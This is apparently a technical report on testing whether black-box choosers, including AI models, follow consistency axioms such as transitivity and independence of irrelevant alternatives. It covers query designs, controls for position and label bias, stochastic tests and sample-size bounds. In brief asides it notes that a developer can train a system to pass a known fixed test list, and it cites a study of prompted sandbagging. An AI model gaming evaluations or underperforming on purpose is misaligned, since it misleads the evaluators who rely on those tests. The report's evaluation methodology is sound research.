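An adaptive design like this path uses earlier answers to choose later questions, which makes each query more likely to be informative. But different systems then get different questions, so their consistency scores come from different experiments, as *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) points out. A respondent who understands the design may also gain by answering untruthfully, since earlier answers determine later prices. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) illustrates this problem with a standard budget experiment.

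A fixed list gives every system the same questions, so it is the best choice for comparing systems, but a developer who knows the list can train a system to pass it. Random questions are harder to prepare for, and the sample-size guarantees in the last two sections depend on them, but many of them cannot reveal a violation. A sensible compromise is to draw questions at random, discard the ones that cannot reveal a violation, and give the rest to every system. Adaptive queries are then most useful for investigating any violations found.

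### Systems that choose the middle option

Adaptive queries can also reveal what rule an inconsistent system follows. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) studies systems that order the options along a scale, such as price or spiciness, and always pick the one at a certain rank. The voter in the first section, who always picks the middle candidate, is one example. The tester doesn't know the scale or the rank, and every menu has the same number of options, k.

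The tester can find the rank with k + 1 queries by taking any k + 1 options and offering every menu that leaves out exactly one of them. The system picks only two of the options, and how often it picks each gives the rank, though not which end of the scale the rank is counted from. With four options and menus of three, a system that always picks the highest-ranked option available picks the top option three times and the second once. A system that always picks the middle option on the menu picks each of the two middle options twice.

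Predicting every choice takes more queries, but far fewer than offering every menu. The procedure has three stages:

1. Offer k options, replace the one picked with a new option, and continue until no new options are left. The k − 1 options left over at the end are ones the system can never pick.
2. Use k − 2 of those as padding. A menu of the padding plus two other options works as a comparison of the two, so the tester can sort all the remaining options.
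3. Offer the first k options in the sorted order to find which rank the system picks.

With 20 options and menus of three, the first stage takes 18 queries, the second at most 54 and the third 1, so the tester can predict the choices from all 1,140 menus after at most 73 queries. For n options, the number of queries grows in proportion to n log n, as in ordinary sorting. If the tester can only watch a stream of random menus, the method that Kleinberg and colleagues give for menus of three needs a number of observations that grows slightly faster than n².

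Like elimination, this procedure assumes that the system follows a rule of the right kind. To test that assumption, the tester has to compare the predictions with the system's picks from new menus.

### Metamorphic and property-based testing

Software engineers have a similar problem when they test a program whose correct output nobody knows. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking whether the outputs of related runs are consistent with each other. For example, it may be impractical to verify that a program has found the shortest route between two points on a large map. But if every road runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination must give the same distance. The tester can also pick a stop along the reported route and ask for the shortest distance from the start to the stop and from the stop to the destination. These two distances must add up to the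 original total.

Contraction consistency fits this pattern. If the tester removes an option the system did not pick, the pick should stay the same, and the tester can check this without knowing which option is best. As in the test with the intermediate stop, the first output determines which second query is valid.

The method's results are only as reliable as the relation being checked. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4 and two open models, using relations such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". On average, 18% of the tests indicated a fault, but the researchers checked 937 of these by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. Many of the others occurred because automatic rewriting can change a text's meaning. Removing an option from a menu is safer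 because it doesn't change the wording of the remaining options.

Property-based testing automates the search for failures. In QuickCheck, a tool by Claessen and Hughes, the programmer states a property that should always hold, and the tool checks it on many randomly generated cases. For contraction consistency, each case could be a random menu and the same menu without one unpicked option.

A random input that causes a failure often contains irrelevant detail, so these tools also "shrink" it by trying simpler versions and keeping any that still fail. In an example from *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026), a randomly generated tree with 31 nodes exposed a bug that one node was enough to trigger.

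Suppose a system picks a from a menu of 20 options but b from a menu of four of them that includes a. The tester can shrink this violation in two stages. The first stage finds a single option whose removal moves the pick away from a. The tester removes half of the 16 extra options from the large menu. If the system still picks a, the switch comes later in the removals, and otherwise it has already happened. Repeating this halving finds the option in four steps. In the second stage, the tester takes the menus just before and just after that removal, tries deleting each of the other options from both, and keeps a deletion if the two picks still conflict. If all goes well, this leaves a pair and a triple, which are easy to understand.

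Shrinking may stop at a failing case that no single deletion can simplify, even though a smaller failing case exists. *Test-Case Selection and Choice Theory* gives an example with a bug that affects every even number and a shrinker that tries halving a number or subtracting 1. From 8 it reaches 4 and then 2, but from 10 it can only try 5 and 9, which are both odd, so it stops at 10. The shrinker itself violates contraction consistency, because its choice of failing case can depend on cases other than the best one available.

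### Controls for AI systems

All of this assumes that two menus differ only in the way the tester intended. With an AI system, many other things can differ.

| Control | False finding it prevents |
|---|---|
| List the options in every order equally often | The tester mistakes a habit of picking a certain place in the list for a preference or a violation |
| Change the labels separately from the order, or omit them | The tester mistakes a liking for the letter A for a liking for the option beside it |
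| Paraphrase the question | The tester mistakes a quirk of one wording for a general failure |
| Use a separate session for every query | The system sees its earlier answers, repeats them and appears consistent |
| Pin the model version | An update between two queries looks like an inconsistency in one system |
| Repeat each query | The tester mistakes chance variation for an effect of the menu |
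| Fix the hypotheses in advance | The tester presents the most striking of many comparisons as if it had been the only one |

The order in which options are presented can cause a false pass as well as a false failure. Someone who always takes the top file from an alphabetical pile, as in the first section, appears to follow a consistent ranking. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) measured how order affects Laya, an open model that answers multiple-choice questions. They asked it 951 questions with the options in several orders, and its answer changed at least once for 25.8% of them. Answers changed for 54% of the questions in the third where the model was least confident, compared with 8% in the third where it was most confident.

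Large models are usually less sensitive to the position of the correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions on a standard test and found that models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. But when GPT-5.2 was prompted to think step by step without its full reasoning mode, its accuracy varied by 3.6 percentage points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Stable accuracy doesn't show that a model chooses consistently, because answers that change from right to wrong can be offset by others that change from wrong to right.

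Rotating a list of three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, puts each option in each position once, but *a* still comes immediately before *b* in two of the three rotations. Using all six orders also puts each option immediately before each of the others equally often. This is impractical for long menus, so the tester can use a random sample of orders instead.

Reordering the options cannot by itself separate the effect of position from the effect of label. If the first option is always labelled A, a system that favours the letter A behaves like one that favours the first position. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports this as a limitation of its design. The tester can vary the letters independently of the order or, more simply, leave them out and ask the system to reply with the text of the option it chooses.

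Paraphrases should apply to the question, and both menus in a pair should use the same version. Rewording the options is riskier. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had AI models judge pairs of responses, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The models switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time.

Repeating each menu matters because a system whose answers vary can seem to violate the axiom even when the added option has no effect. Suppose it picks a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time, whether or not c is on the menu. A tester who offers each menu once will see different picks 32% of the time. The tester should record each answer separately, since averaging them can make an erratic system look rational. Blundell and colleagues note that the average purchase of many random buyers looks like that of a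 utility maximizer who spends an equal share on every good.

Fixing the hypotheses before testing keeps the tester from choosing them to fit the results. If 50 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. In their study of Jev, Rajput and colleagues registered their items and analysis code before taking any measurements. They also shuffled the queries and repeated the original menus at the end to check whether the model had drifted.

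### A protocol for contraction consistency

The following protocol, original to this report, tests whether adding a third option changes a system's choice between two others. It uses 100 items and 3,600 queries.

1. Write 100 pairs of options {a,b}, and for each pair an added option c that the system is unlikely to pick. Choose the items to represent the decisions that the system will actually make.
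2. Record the items, the rules below and the model version, and make no changes after the first query.
3. Prepare 12 queries for each pair, six in each order, and 12 for each triple, two in each of the six orders. Use two wordings of the question equally often in every order, and no letters or numbers as labels.
4. Shuffle all 2,400 queries and send each in a new session. Then send the 1,200 pair queries again as a check for drift.
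5. Call a pick settled if the system chose the same option at least 10 times out of 12.
6. Count a violation if the settled pick is a from the pair and b from the triple, or the reverse. Count the item as uninformative if either menu has no settled pick or if the system settles on c.
7. Apply the same rule to the first and second runs of the pairs. If settled picks have reversed there too, the system has drifted and the violations in step 6 are not reliable evidence against the axiom.
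8. Repeat each violation with fresh queries and a third wording, and report how many remain.

The threshold of 10 out of 12 makes false alarms rare. Even if the system picks between a and b by tossing a fair coin each time, an item has at most about a 1 in 1,300 chance of counting as a violation. In 100 such items, the chance of two or more violations is below 0.3%. A system that always picks the first option listed produces no settled picks, so the protocol classes its items as uninformative rather than as passes or failures.

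If all 100 items are informative and none shows a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system would violate the axiom on at most about 3% of similar items. With only 50 informative items, the limit rises to about 6%.

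## How are axioms tested when the answers vary at random?

Suppose a system ranks a above b and b above c but answers each pair wrongly one time in five. If a tester offers each of the three pairs once, the answers form a cycle with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Five options make ten triples, so one round of questions would show 1.6 cyclic triples on average, even though the system has a consistent ranking. A system with the same error rate whose preferences among three options are actually cyclic would show a cycle only 52% of the time. So neither the presence nor the absence of a cycle in a single round proves whether a noisy system has a consistent ranking.

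The tester has to repeat each question, estimate the probability of each answer, and restate the axiom as a condition on those probabilities. There are two common ways to restate transitivity, and the same system can satisfy one and violate the other.

### Weak stochastic transitivity

Let p(a,b) be the probability that the system picks a from {a,b}. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2, then p(a,c) is at least 1/2. *On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) also defines two stricter versions. Under the same condition, the moderate version requires p(a,c) to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, and the strong version requires it to be at least the larger. Bradley–Terry models satisfy even the strong version, because the odds of picking a over c equal the odds of picking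 a over b times the odds of picking b over c.

The weak version suits a system that has one fixed ranking and makes random mistakes. If it errs less than half the time on every pair, its more frequent choice in each pair will follow the ranking. But the condition depends only on which side of 1/2 each probability falls, so it doesn't distinguish a probability of 0.500001 from certainty. A system can also fail the condition without ever making an intransitive choice.

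### Random rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who lets his advisor choose between two of three meeting places, A, B and C. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, and the student concludes that her preferences are intransitive. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place closer to her classroom. Her rankings by distance on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each choice follows a ranking, but the majorities form a cycle, as they did for the three voters with these rankings in the first section.

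The random-ranking model describes choosers like her. It assumes that the system draws a ranking from a probability distribution each time it answers and follows that ranking without error. The probability p(a,b) is then the total probability of all rankings that put a above b.

The model implies a condition called the triangle inequality:

p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1.

To see why, consider a single ranking and count 1 for each comparison that holds in it. If a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If at most one of the first two comparisons holds, the sum can't exceed 1 either. An average over rankings therefore can't exceed 1. For up to five options, a random-ranking model fits the pairwise probabilities exactly when every triple satisfies the inequality in every order. For six or more options, further conditions apply.

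| p(a,b), p(b,c), p(a,c) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Left side of the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 (the advisor) | Fails | 1, holds |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | Holds | 1.1, fails |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 (one ranking, 20% errors) | Holds | 0.8, holds |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | Fails | 1.6, fails |

The second row is more surprising. Regenwetter and colleagues use it to describe another student's advisor, who looks more consistent but couldn't be choosing by distance. If he is closer to A than B 90% of the time and closer to B than C 90% of the time, he must be closer to A than C at least 80% of the time, but he chooses A over C only 70% of the time. He could still have one fixed ranking and make mistakes in 10% of his choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. Failing the triangle inequality therefore rules out random rankings without error, but it doesn't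 rule out transitive preferences.

The difference matters whenever a tester pools answers from several sources. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. These figures violate the strong version of stochastic transitivity. That could mean KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare, but the same figures would also come from a crowd in which everyone has a fixed ranking, if 39% of people put Fruit Snacks above KitKat and the rankings were otherwise mixed in the right proportions. Si tested two existing data sets and found that differences between people explained both well.

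### Tversky's gamblers

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known evidence of intransitive choice. From 18 volunteers he selected eight who seemed prone to it. He offered each person all ten pairs of five gambles, 20 times per pair, with other questions in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. The gambles with larger prizes had smaller chances of winning. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a person chose it more than half the time. He found cycles in these preferences and concluded that individuals could be intransitive.

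This conclusion has two problems. First, as with the advisor, majorities can form a cycle even if each choice follows a ranking. Second, majority cycles can arise by chance. Suppose a person is indifferent among all five gambles and tosses a fair coin for every choice. If the tester offers each pair 21 times, so that no ties occur, each majority is also a coin toss. The person then shows at least one majority cycle 88% of the time, the same rate as a system that answers all ten pairs at random. More repeats do not help, because the true probabilities are all one half, which is exactly on the boundary of the condition.

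Standard significance tests are invalid at such boundaries. Iverson and Falmagne worked out a correct test in 1985, and only one of Tversky's violations remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

They then tested the same data against the 20 triangle inequalities for five options. Six of the eight people broke at least one, but only one person did so by more than chance could explain. The number of broken inequalities was a poor guide to how strong the evidence against the model was. One person broke six, with a p-value of 0.34, meaning that a chooser who fits the model could easily produce deviations that large. Another broke only one but had a lower p-value, 0.20.

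Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 people, not selected in advance, and three sets of gambles, giving 54 data sets. Two of these violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same person. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three such results by chance. They found four significant violations in 107 data sets pooled from earlier studies. But when they reanalyzed a study of 12 birds, they found significant violations in four of the birds.

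Counting cycles would have led to very different conclusions. In the new experiment, 20 rounds of answers contained 200 triples for each person and set of gambles. The two data sets that failed the test had 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while others passed with as many as 55, slightly more than the average of 50 expected from coin tosses. The count can mislead even without noise. If a system ranks 102 options and its only mistake is to pick the worst over the best, that creates 100 cyclic triples, whereas reversing two options that are two places apart creates only one.

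Another common method is to check whether intransitive sets of answers occur more often than they would under random choice. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a technical companion by the same team, points out that this benchmark becomes useless as options are added. With seven options, 99.76% of possible sets of answers are intransitive, so even a system that was never transitive would barely exceed the chance rate.

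The reanalysis shows that Tversky's data are weak evidence of intransitive preferences, but it is less persuasive as evidence that people are transitive. In simulations, the test rejected 76.6% of 1,000 alternatives drawn at random from outside the random-ranking model, but some intransitive choosers fit the model. Suppose a system prefers a to b, b to c and c to a in half of all rounds, and has the opposite three preferences in the other half. Its answers form a cycle in every round, but each pairwise probability is 1/2, so these probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and every triangle inequality.

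### True preferences and errors

Birnbaum (2011) replied in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that testers should look at whole patterns of answers instead of separate percentages. In this "true and error" approach, a person has a true preference for every pair during a session but sometimes answers wrongly. The tester asks each question twice in the same session. If the error rate is e, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so disagreement on 32% of repeats implies an error rate of 20%.

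Repeating the questions also makes a cycle much more informative. If 20% of answers are errors, a person with cyclic preferences is about three times as likely to show a cycle in one round as a person with a ranking, and 15 times as likely to show the same cycle in two rounds.

Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, set out the model for three pairs. There are eight possible patterns of true preferences, two of them cyclic. The probability of observing a particular cycle is

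the sum, over all eight patterns, of (share of people with that pattern) × (probability that errors turn it into the cycle).

The model has ten free quantities: three error rates and eight shares that must add up to one. If the tester asks each question once, the frequencies of the eight answer patterns supply only seven independent numbers, which many combinations of the ten quantities can fit. Asking each question twice gives 64 patterns, which the researchers condense into 16 counts. These supply 15 independent numbers, enough to estimate the ten quantities and leave five for testing the model. The tester can then check whether the model needs any cyclic preferences to fit the data.

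Birnbaum and colleagues applied this to gambles designed to produce a cycle:

- A pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 5% chance.
- B pays $96 with a 90% chance and $12 with a 10% chance.
- C pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 10% chance.

A is plainly better than B, and B is plainly better than C. A and C are harder to compare, and in earlier experiments about 70% of undergraduates chose gambles like C over gambles like A. If people preferred C to A but still preferred A to B and B to C, their preferences would form a cycle. The model estimated that very few people, if any, truly had such preferences, so the two sides agreed on the main question.

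The triangle-inequality test assumes that a person's answers are independent and that their probabilities stay the same throughout. Birnbaum and colleagues found that people chose the worse gamble less often as the session went on, and that their answers were not independent. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) had already objected in *Reply* that Birnbaum's earlier tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates and that their results did not replicate within the same participant. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* reports that, in later simulations, tests based on percentages could not distinguish transitive from intransitive sources, while the true-and-error analysis could.

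Independence is an attractive assumption because it makes the problem manageable. With five options and 20 repeats, there are 2^200 possible records. If the rounds are independent of each other, 1,023 free probabilities describe the chooser. If all the answers are independent, ten are enough.

If a system keeps no memory between sessions, a tester can guarantee independent answers by opening a new session for every query. But this removes the evidence that the true-and-error method relies on. The answers then depend only on the pairwise probabilities, so no analysis can distinguish a system that switches between opposite cycles from one that picks each answer by coin toss. To look for a preference that lasts through a session, the tester has to ask several questions in that session and accept that earlier answers may influence later ones.

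Response times can also provide evidence, because people usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. The times can therefore reveal which option someone prefers even if their errors lean towards the other. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, applied this method to two existing data sets. Among the cycles where the data revealed the preference in every pair, 19% and 14% respectively reflected intransitive preferences rather than errors. Typically, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance for a lot more money. Intransitive preferences therefore seem to exist, but raw counts of cycles greatly exaggerate how common they are.

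### How many repeats does transitivity take?

Haddenhorst and colleagues calculated how many comparisons a tester needs if answers arrive one at a time and the test can stop when the evidence is sufficient. They assume that each probability differs from 1/2 by more than some margin h. A simple method compares every pair often enough to determine its majority, then checks the majorities for cycles. For m options and a 5% limit on both kinds of error, it needs

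m(m − 1)/2 × (1/(2h²)) × ln(m(m − 1)/0.1)

comparisons, with the number per pair rounded up.

| Options | Pairs | Comparisons if every probability is below 20% or above 80% | Comparisons if every probability is below 40% or above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 300 | 2,650 |
| 20 | 190 | 8,740 | 78,470 |

By the same formula, Tversky's 20 repeats per pair would be enough only if every probability were below about 14% or above about 86%.

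Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, where the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to m²/h². The m² appears because a single reversed pair can create a cycle, so the tester has to settle almost every pair, as when certifying a ranking exactly.

An improved method can reduce the number of comparisons by skipping pairs that can no longer complete a cycle and stopping as soon as the settled majorities contain one. As options were added in simulations with intransitive systems, the simple method needed more comparisons, about 56,000 with eight options, while the improved method mostly needed fewer.

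For the moderate and strong versions, the expected number of comparisons is infinite in the worst case, even with a margin around 1/2. For example, one system can satisfy the strong version with p(a,c) exactly equal to the larger of the other two probabilities, while another falls slightly short. As the shortfall shrinks, the number of comparisons needed to detect it grows without limit, so a tester has to tolerate small violations of these conditions.

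### Buses, clones and Luce's IIA

Transitivity concerns only pairs. Luce's IIA also restricts larger menus. Written as a formula, the condition from the first section is that, for any menu M containing a and b,

P(a from M) / P(b from M) = P(a from {a,b}) / P(b from {a,b}).

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu published what *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) calls the standard counterexample to Luce's IIA. In its usual form, a traveller goes by car half the time and by red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, making it a clone of the red one. The traveller doesn't care about colour and so takes the two buses equally often. IIA requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely, so all three must have a probability of one-third. The car's share would therefore fall from one-half to one-third just because the company added a bus in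 another colour. With nine colours of bus, it would fall to 10%.

A sensible traveller would keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The ratio of car to red bus then changes from one to two, which violates the axiom. Yet a random-ranking model can explain these choices. The car ranks above both buses on half of all days and below both on the other half, and each day either bus is equally likely to rank above the other. A tester who finds that clones change the ratios has therefore refuted Luce's formula, but the choices may still come from transitive preferences.

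Random rankings do imply a weaker condition, called regularity. Under regularity, adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. If a ranking puts b first among a, b and c, it also puts b above a, so the probability of choosing b cannot rise when c is added. The traveller satisfies regularity. The camera poll in the first section violates it, because camera B's share rose from 52% to 68% when the inferior camera C was added. Unless the rise came from sampling error or a difference between the people who answered the two questions, no mixture of fixed rankings can explain it. The camera poll is therefore a more serious violation of Luce's IIA than the traveller.

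### Statistical tests of Luce's IIA

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, recount that Luce, in the book that introduced the axiom, considered testing it by comparing the ratio of two options' choice probabilities in a pair and in a triple. He estimated that this would take thousands of observations. A modern calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a gets 60% of the picks from {a,b} but, when c is added, only 55% of the picks that go to a or b. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 1,530 picks of a or b from each menu.

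Economists developed more general tests from 1977 onwards. The best known, by Hausman and McFadden, works as follows:

1. Estimate the strengths in Luce's formula from the whole record.
2. Remove an option and estimate the other strengths again from the remaining picks.
3. Reject the axiom if the two sets of estimates differ by more than chance should allow.

If the axiom holds, removing an option shouldn't change the relative strengths of the others. The Small–Hsiao and Horowitz tests use the same idea.

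These tests were unreliable. Fry and Harris found in simulations that the real false-alarm rates could be far from the stated ones, and that data sets of practical size were much too small for the approximations behind the tests. Cheng and Long confirmed the problem, finding that the tests often rejected data generated by Luce's own formula, even with extremely large samples, and often accepted data generated by other models. A rejection by one of these tests is therefore weak evidence against the axiom.

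The Hausman–McFadden test also checks less than its usual description suggests. Seshadri and Ugander point out that it checks only whether removing one chosen option changes the estimated strengths, and that many violations do not change those estimates. A fully general alternative compares Luce's formula with a model that gives every menu its own free probabilities. This comparison is valid for large samples, but the tester has to estimate all those probabilities, about ten million with 20 options.

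### Why a general test needs so much data

Seshadri and Ugander asked how well any possible test of Luce's IIA could do. Each observation is a randomly drawn menu and the system's pick from it. A test uses N independent observations to distinguish a system that satisfies IIA from one whose distribution of menus and picks differs by at least δ from that of every system that does. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A test's score is its average error rate on the worst pair of systems, one of each kind, so guessing scores 1/2.

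Luce's axiom can fail only if the collection of menus contains a cycle. To check for one, the tester can draw a point for every option and every menu, connect each menu to its options, and see whether the lines form a closed loop. With only {a,b} and {b,c}, there is no cycle, and any probabilities fit Luce's formula because the tester can set the strength of a relative to b and then the strength of c relative to b. Adding {a,c} creates a cycle, and the first two ratios then determine the third. Adding {a,b,c} to {a,b} also creates one, since both menus contain a and b.

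Each loop is another place where a violation could be. For example, the 21 pairs formed by seven options can be split into seven triangles that share no pairs. If a system picks each option half the time from every pair, the three probabilities in each triangle can be changed to 55–45 in a circle, so that a slightly beats b, b slightly beats c and c slightly beats a. Every option still wins half its comparisons overall, so all the estimated strengths stay equal. The circle in each triangle can run in either direction, which gives 2^7 = 128 different systems that violate the axiom.

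A test has to catch all of them without knowing their directions. The tester learns nothing from one pick from a triangle, because either answer is equally likely when the direction is unknown. Several picks help only if they come from the same triangle and agree. As in the birthday problem, where shared birthdays become common once the number of people reaches roughly the square root of the number of days, the number of observations must grow roughly with the square root of the number of places where a violation can occur.

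For n options, the minimum number of observations is at least some constant times

- √(n × 2^n) / (log(n)^(5/2) × δ²) if the test covers all menus;
- n / δ² if it covers all pairs.

| Menus covered | Number with 20 options | Number with 40 options | Increase in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,048,555 | About 1.1 trillion | About 860-fold |
| All pairs | 190 | 780 | 2-fold |

The theorem does not give the constants, so it shows how the required number of observations grows but not how many a particular test needs. When a test covers all menus, that number grows exponentially, and with too few observations every test does little better than guessing on some pair of systems. Seshadri and Ugander conclude that testers should decide in advance which menus matter. For example, a tester who only cares about pairs and triples need not check menus of 17 options for violations.

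When data are very scarce, they suggest testing a single loop of pairs, such as {a,b}, {b,c}, {c,d} and {d,a}. Their bound then no longer grows with the number of options. A loop of 20 pairs was almost useless for testing definite choices, but it works here because small biases in the probabilities add up around the loop. If each option is chosen over the next 55% of the time, about 800 picks in total are enough to detect the pattern, whether the loop has 20 pairs or 40. However, the test checks only one relation among the probabilities and misses every violation outside the loop.

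### Matching results for pairs

A lower bound limits how well any test can do, but it doesn't show that some test reaches that limit. For pairs, Makur and Singh provided a test that does, in their 2024 work on Bradley–Terry–Luce models (another name for Bradley–Terry models). Their test fits the best such model and measures how far the observed percentages are from it. With n options and k comparisons per pair, the smallest departure it can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). They also prove that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They measure departures roughly by the root-mean-square error over pairs instead of total variation, but their rate agrees with Seshadri and Ugander's rate for pairs.

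The formula implies that doubling the number of options lets the tester halve the number of comparisons per pair and still detect the same departure. The number of pairs roughly quadruples, so the total number of comparisons roughly doubles, as in the table. With enough options, a small, fixed number of comparisons per pair is enough. That number is far too small to estimate any single probability well, but a departure spread over many pairs can be detected when the results are combined.

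*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the result to models in which the probability of picking one option over another is some other fixed function of the difference in their strengths, such as one based on the bell curve. If the tester compares every pair, the rate is the same. The extension helps to distinguish a system that fails the test because it lacks stable strengths from one that has them but doesn't follow the exact formula that Luce's axiom requires. Both the test and the bounds assume that no probability is too close to 0 or 1.

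### Does repeating chosen questions close the gap?

These bounds are compatible with the earlier result for the triangle tester, because the two assume different kinds of access. The triangle tester needs only 22 random triangles to detect an average departure of 5 percentage points from a Bradley–Terry model, however many options there are, but it chooses all three pairs of each triangle and obtains each probability exactly. In Seshadri and Ugander's setting, each observation is a single pick from a random menu. Sixty-six random picks from the 780 pairs of 40 options would cover all three sides of only about five of the 9,880 triangles on average. Most of those sides would have a single pick, which gives almost no information about a probability.

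Many testers of black boxes see only the system's picks, but can choose a question and repeat it. Seshadri and Ugander argue that their bound still holds when the tester chooses how often each menu appears. But they assume that observations are drawn independently from one fixed set of menu weights, and that every menu in the collection has some weight. A tester who selects a few triangles at random and spends every query on them falls outside this setup. What follows is an inference from the published results, not a published theorem.

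The systems used to prove the bound for pairs are the hardest to detect from random observations, but they are easy to detect with repeated questions. In these systems, every pair leans 55–45 in one direction or the other. Around any triangle of three options, each pair multiplies the odds by 55/45 or 45/55. Three such factors cannot cancel out, so every triangle is unbalanced, and the tester can pick one at random and repeat its three pairs. About 2,400 repeats of each pair, or 7,100 queries in total, give an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance at the 5% level, whether there are 20 options or 2,000.

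In other systems the departures may be concentrated in a few triangles. By the earlier proof, if the average departure is at least ε, so is the average discrepancy of the triangles. At least a fraction ε/2 of the triangles therefore have a discrepancy of at least ε/2. The tester needs a few times 1/ε triangles to find one of these, and a number of repeats proportional to 1/ε² to recognize it.

Repetition therefore closes the gap as far as the number of options is concerned, but greater precision requires many more queries. If ε is 0.05 and all probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a rough calculation gives 60 triangles, about 55,000 repeats of each pair and some ten million queries, compared with 66 for the exact tester. A better plan would use few repeats on many triangles to look for large imbalances and many repeats on a few triangles to look for small ones. This reduces the growth in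 queries from 1/ε³ to about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, but each query still yields only one pick.

The limits on the probabilities are essential. Suppose the odds of a over b are 1,000 to 1 and the odds of b over c are 1 to 1,000. Luce's formula predicts that the system picks a over c half the time. If the odds of b over c are 1 to 4,000 instead, it predicts 20%. To know which prediction to test, the tester has to distinguish an event that happens once in about 1,000 queries from one that happens once in about 4,000, which takes thousands of repeats. The number of repeats needed grows without limit as the rare event becomes rarer. If a system almost always gives the same answer to each pair, the tester may never be able to tell from its picks alone whether a triangle is balanced, although the picks quickly show whether its majorities form a cycle.

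Repetition helps even more when the test covers all menus. With 40 options, a random sample will almost never contain the same menu twice, so the tester cannot estimate any menu's probabilities. A tester who can repeat menus could first estimate the strengths from many picks from the full menu, then choose a few other menus at random and repeat each until its probabilities are clear. If no option is much stronger or weaker than the rest, the number of picks per menu grows only in proportion to the number of options. The number of menus depends only on ε, so the total number of picks no longer grows exponentially. As with definite choices, this test detects departures that are large on average over all menus and would probably miss a violation confined to pairs.

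## How are voting rules and other group decision procedures tested?

A tester can treat a committee, an election count or a program that merges rankings as a black box. Each query is a profile, which lists one ranking from each member, and the output is the group's order for every pair of options. Under Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the group's order of two options may depend only on how the members order those two.

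### Redrawing everything except one pair

The direct test has four steps:

1. Draw a random profile, pick two options, A and B, and record the group's order of them.
2. Keep each member's order of A and B, and redraw the rest of each ranking at random.
3. Submit the new profile. If the group's order of A and B has changed, the two profiles together prove a violation.
4. Repeat with more redraws, more starting profiles and other pairs.

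The Borda count, the points system from the first section, fails this test with five members.

| Profile | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members rank A, B, C; two rank B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Three members rank A, B, C; two rank B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 |

B leads in the first profile and A in the second, although no member has changed their mind about A and B.

How quickly the test finds this depends heavily on the starting profile. There are 243 profiles in which the same three members prefer A to B and the other two prefer B to A. A leads in 191, B leads in eight, and 44 are ties. A tester who starts with B ahead has a 79% chance of seeing A ahead after one redraw, but a tester who starts with A ahead needs about 90 redraws for a 95% chance of seeing B ahead. With five members and three options, there are only 7,776 possible profiles, so the tester could check them all, but with 20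 members there are 3.7 quadrillion.

Most voting rules fail the test on some set of votes, so it is useful to measure how badly they fail. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) remove one option at a time, rerun the rule on the rest, and count how many swaps of neighbouring options separate the new order from the old one. A score of 1 means that no removal changes the order of the remaining options, and 0 means that every removal reverses it. In the first Borda profile, removing C puts A ahead of B, while removing A or B changes nothing, so the score is 2/3. Plurality, which counts only first places, scores 1 on the same profile. But across 1,070 Scottish local elections and a set of simulated ones, the Borda count consistently scored highest of the five rules they compared.

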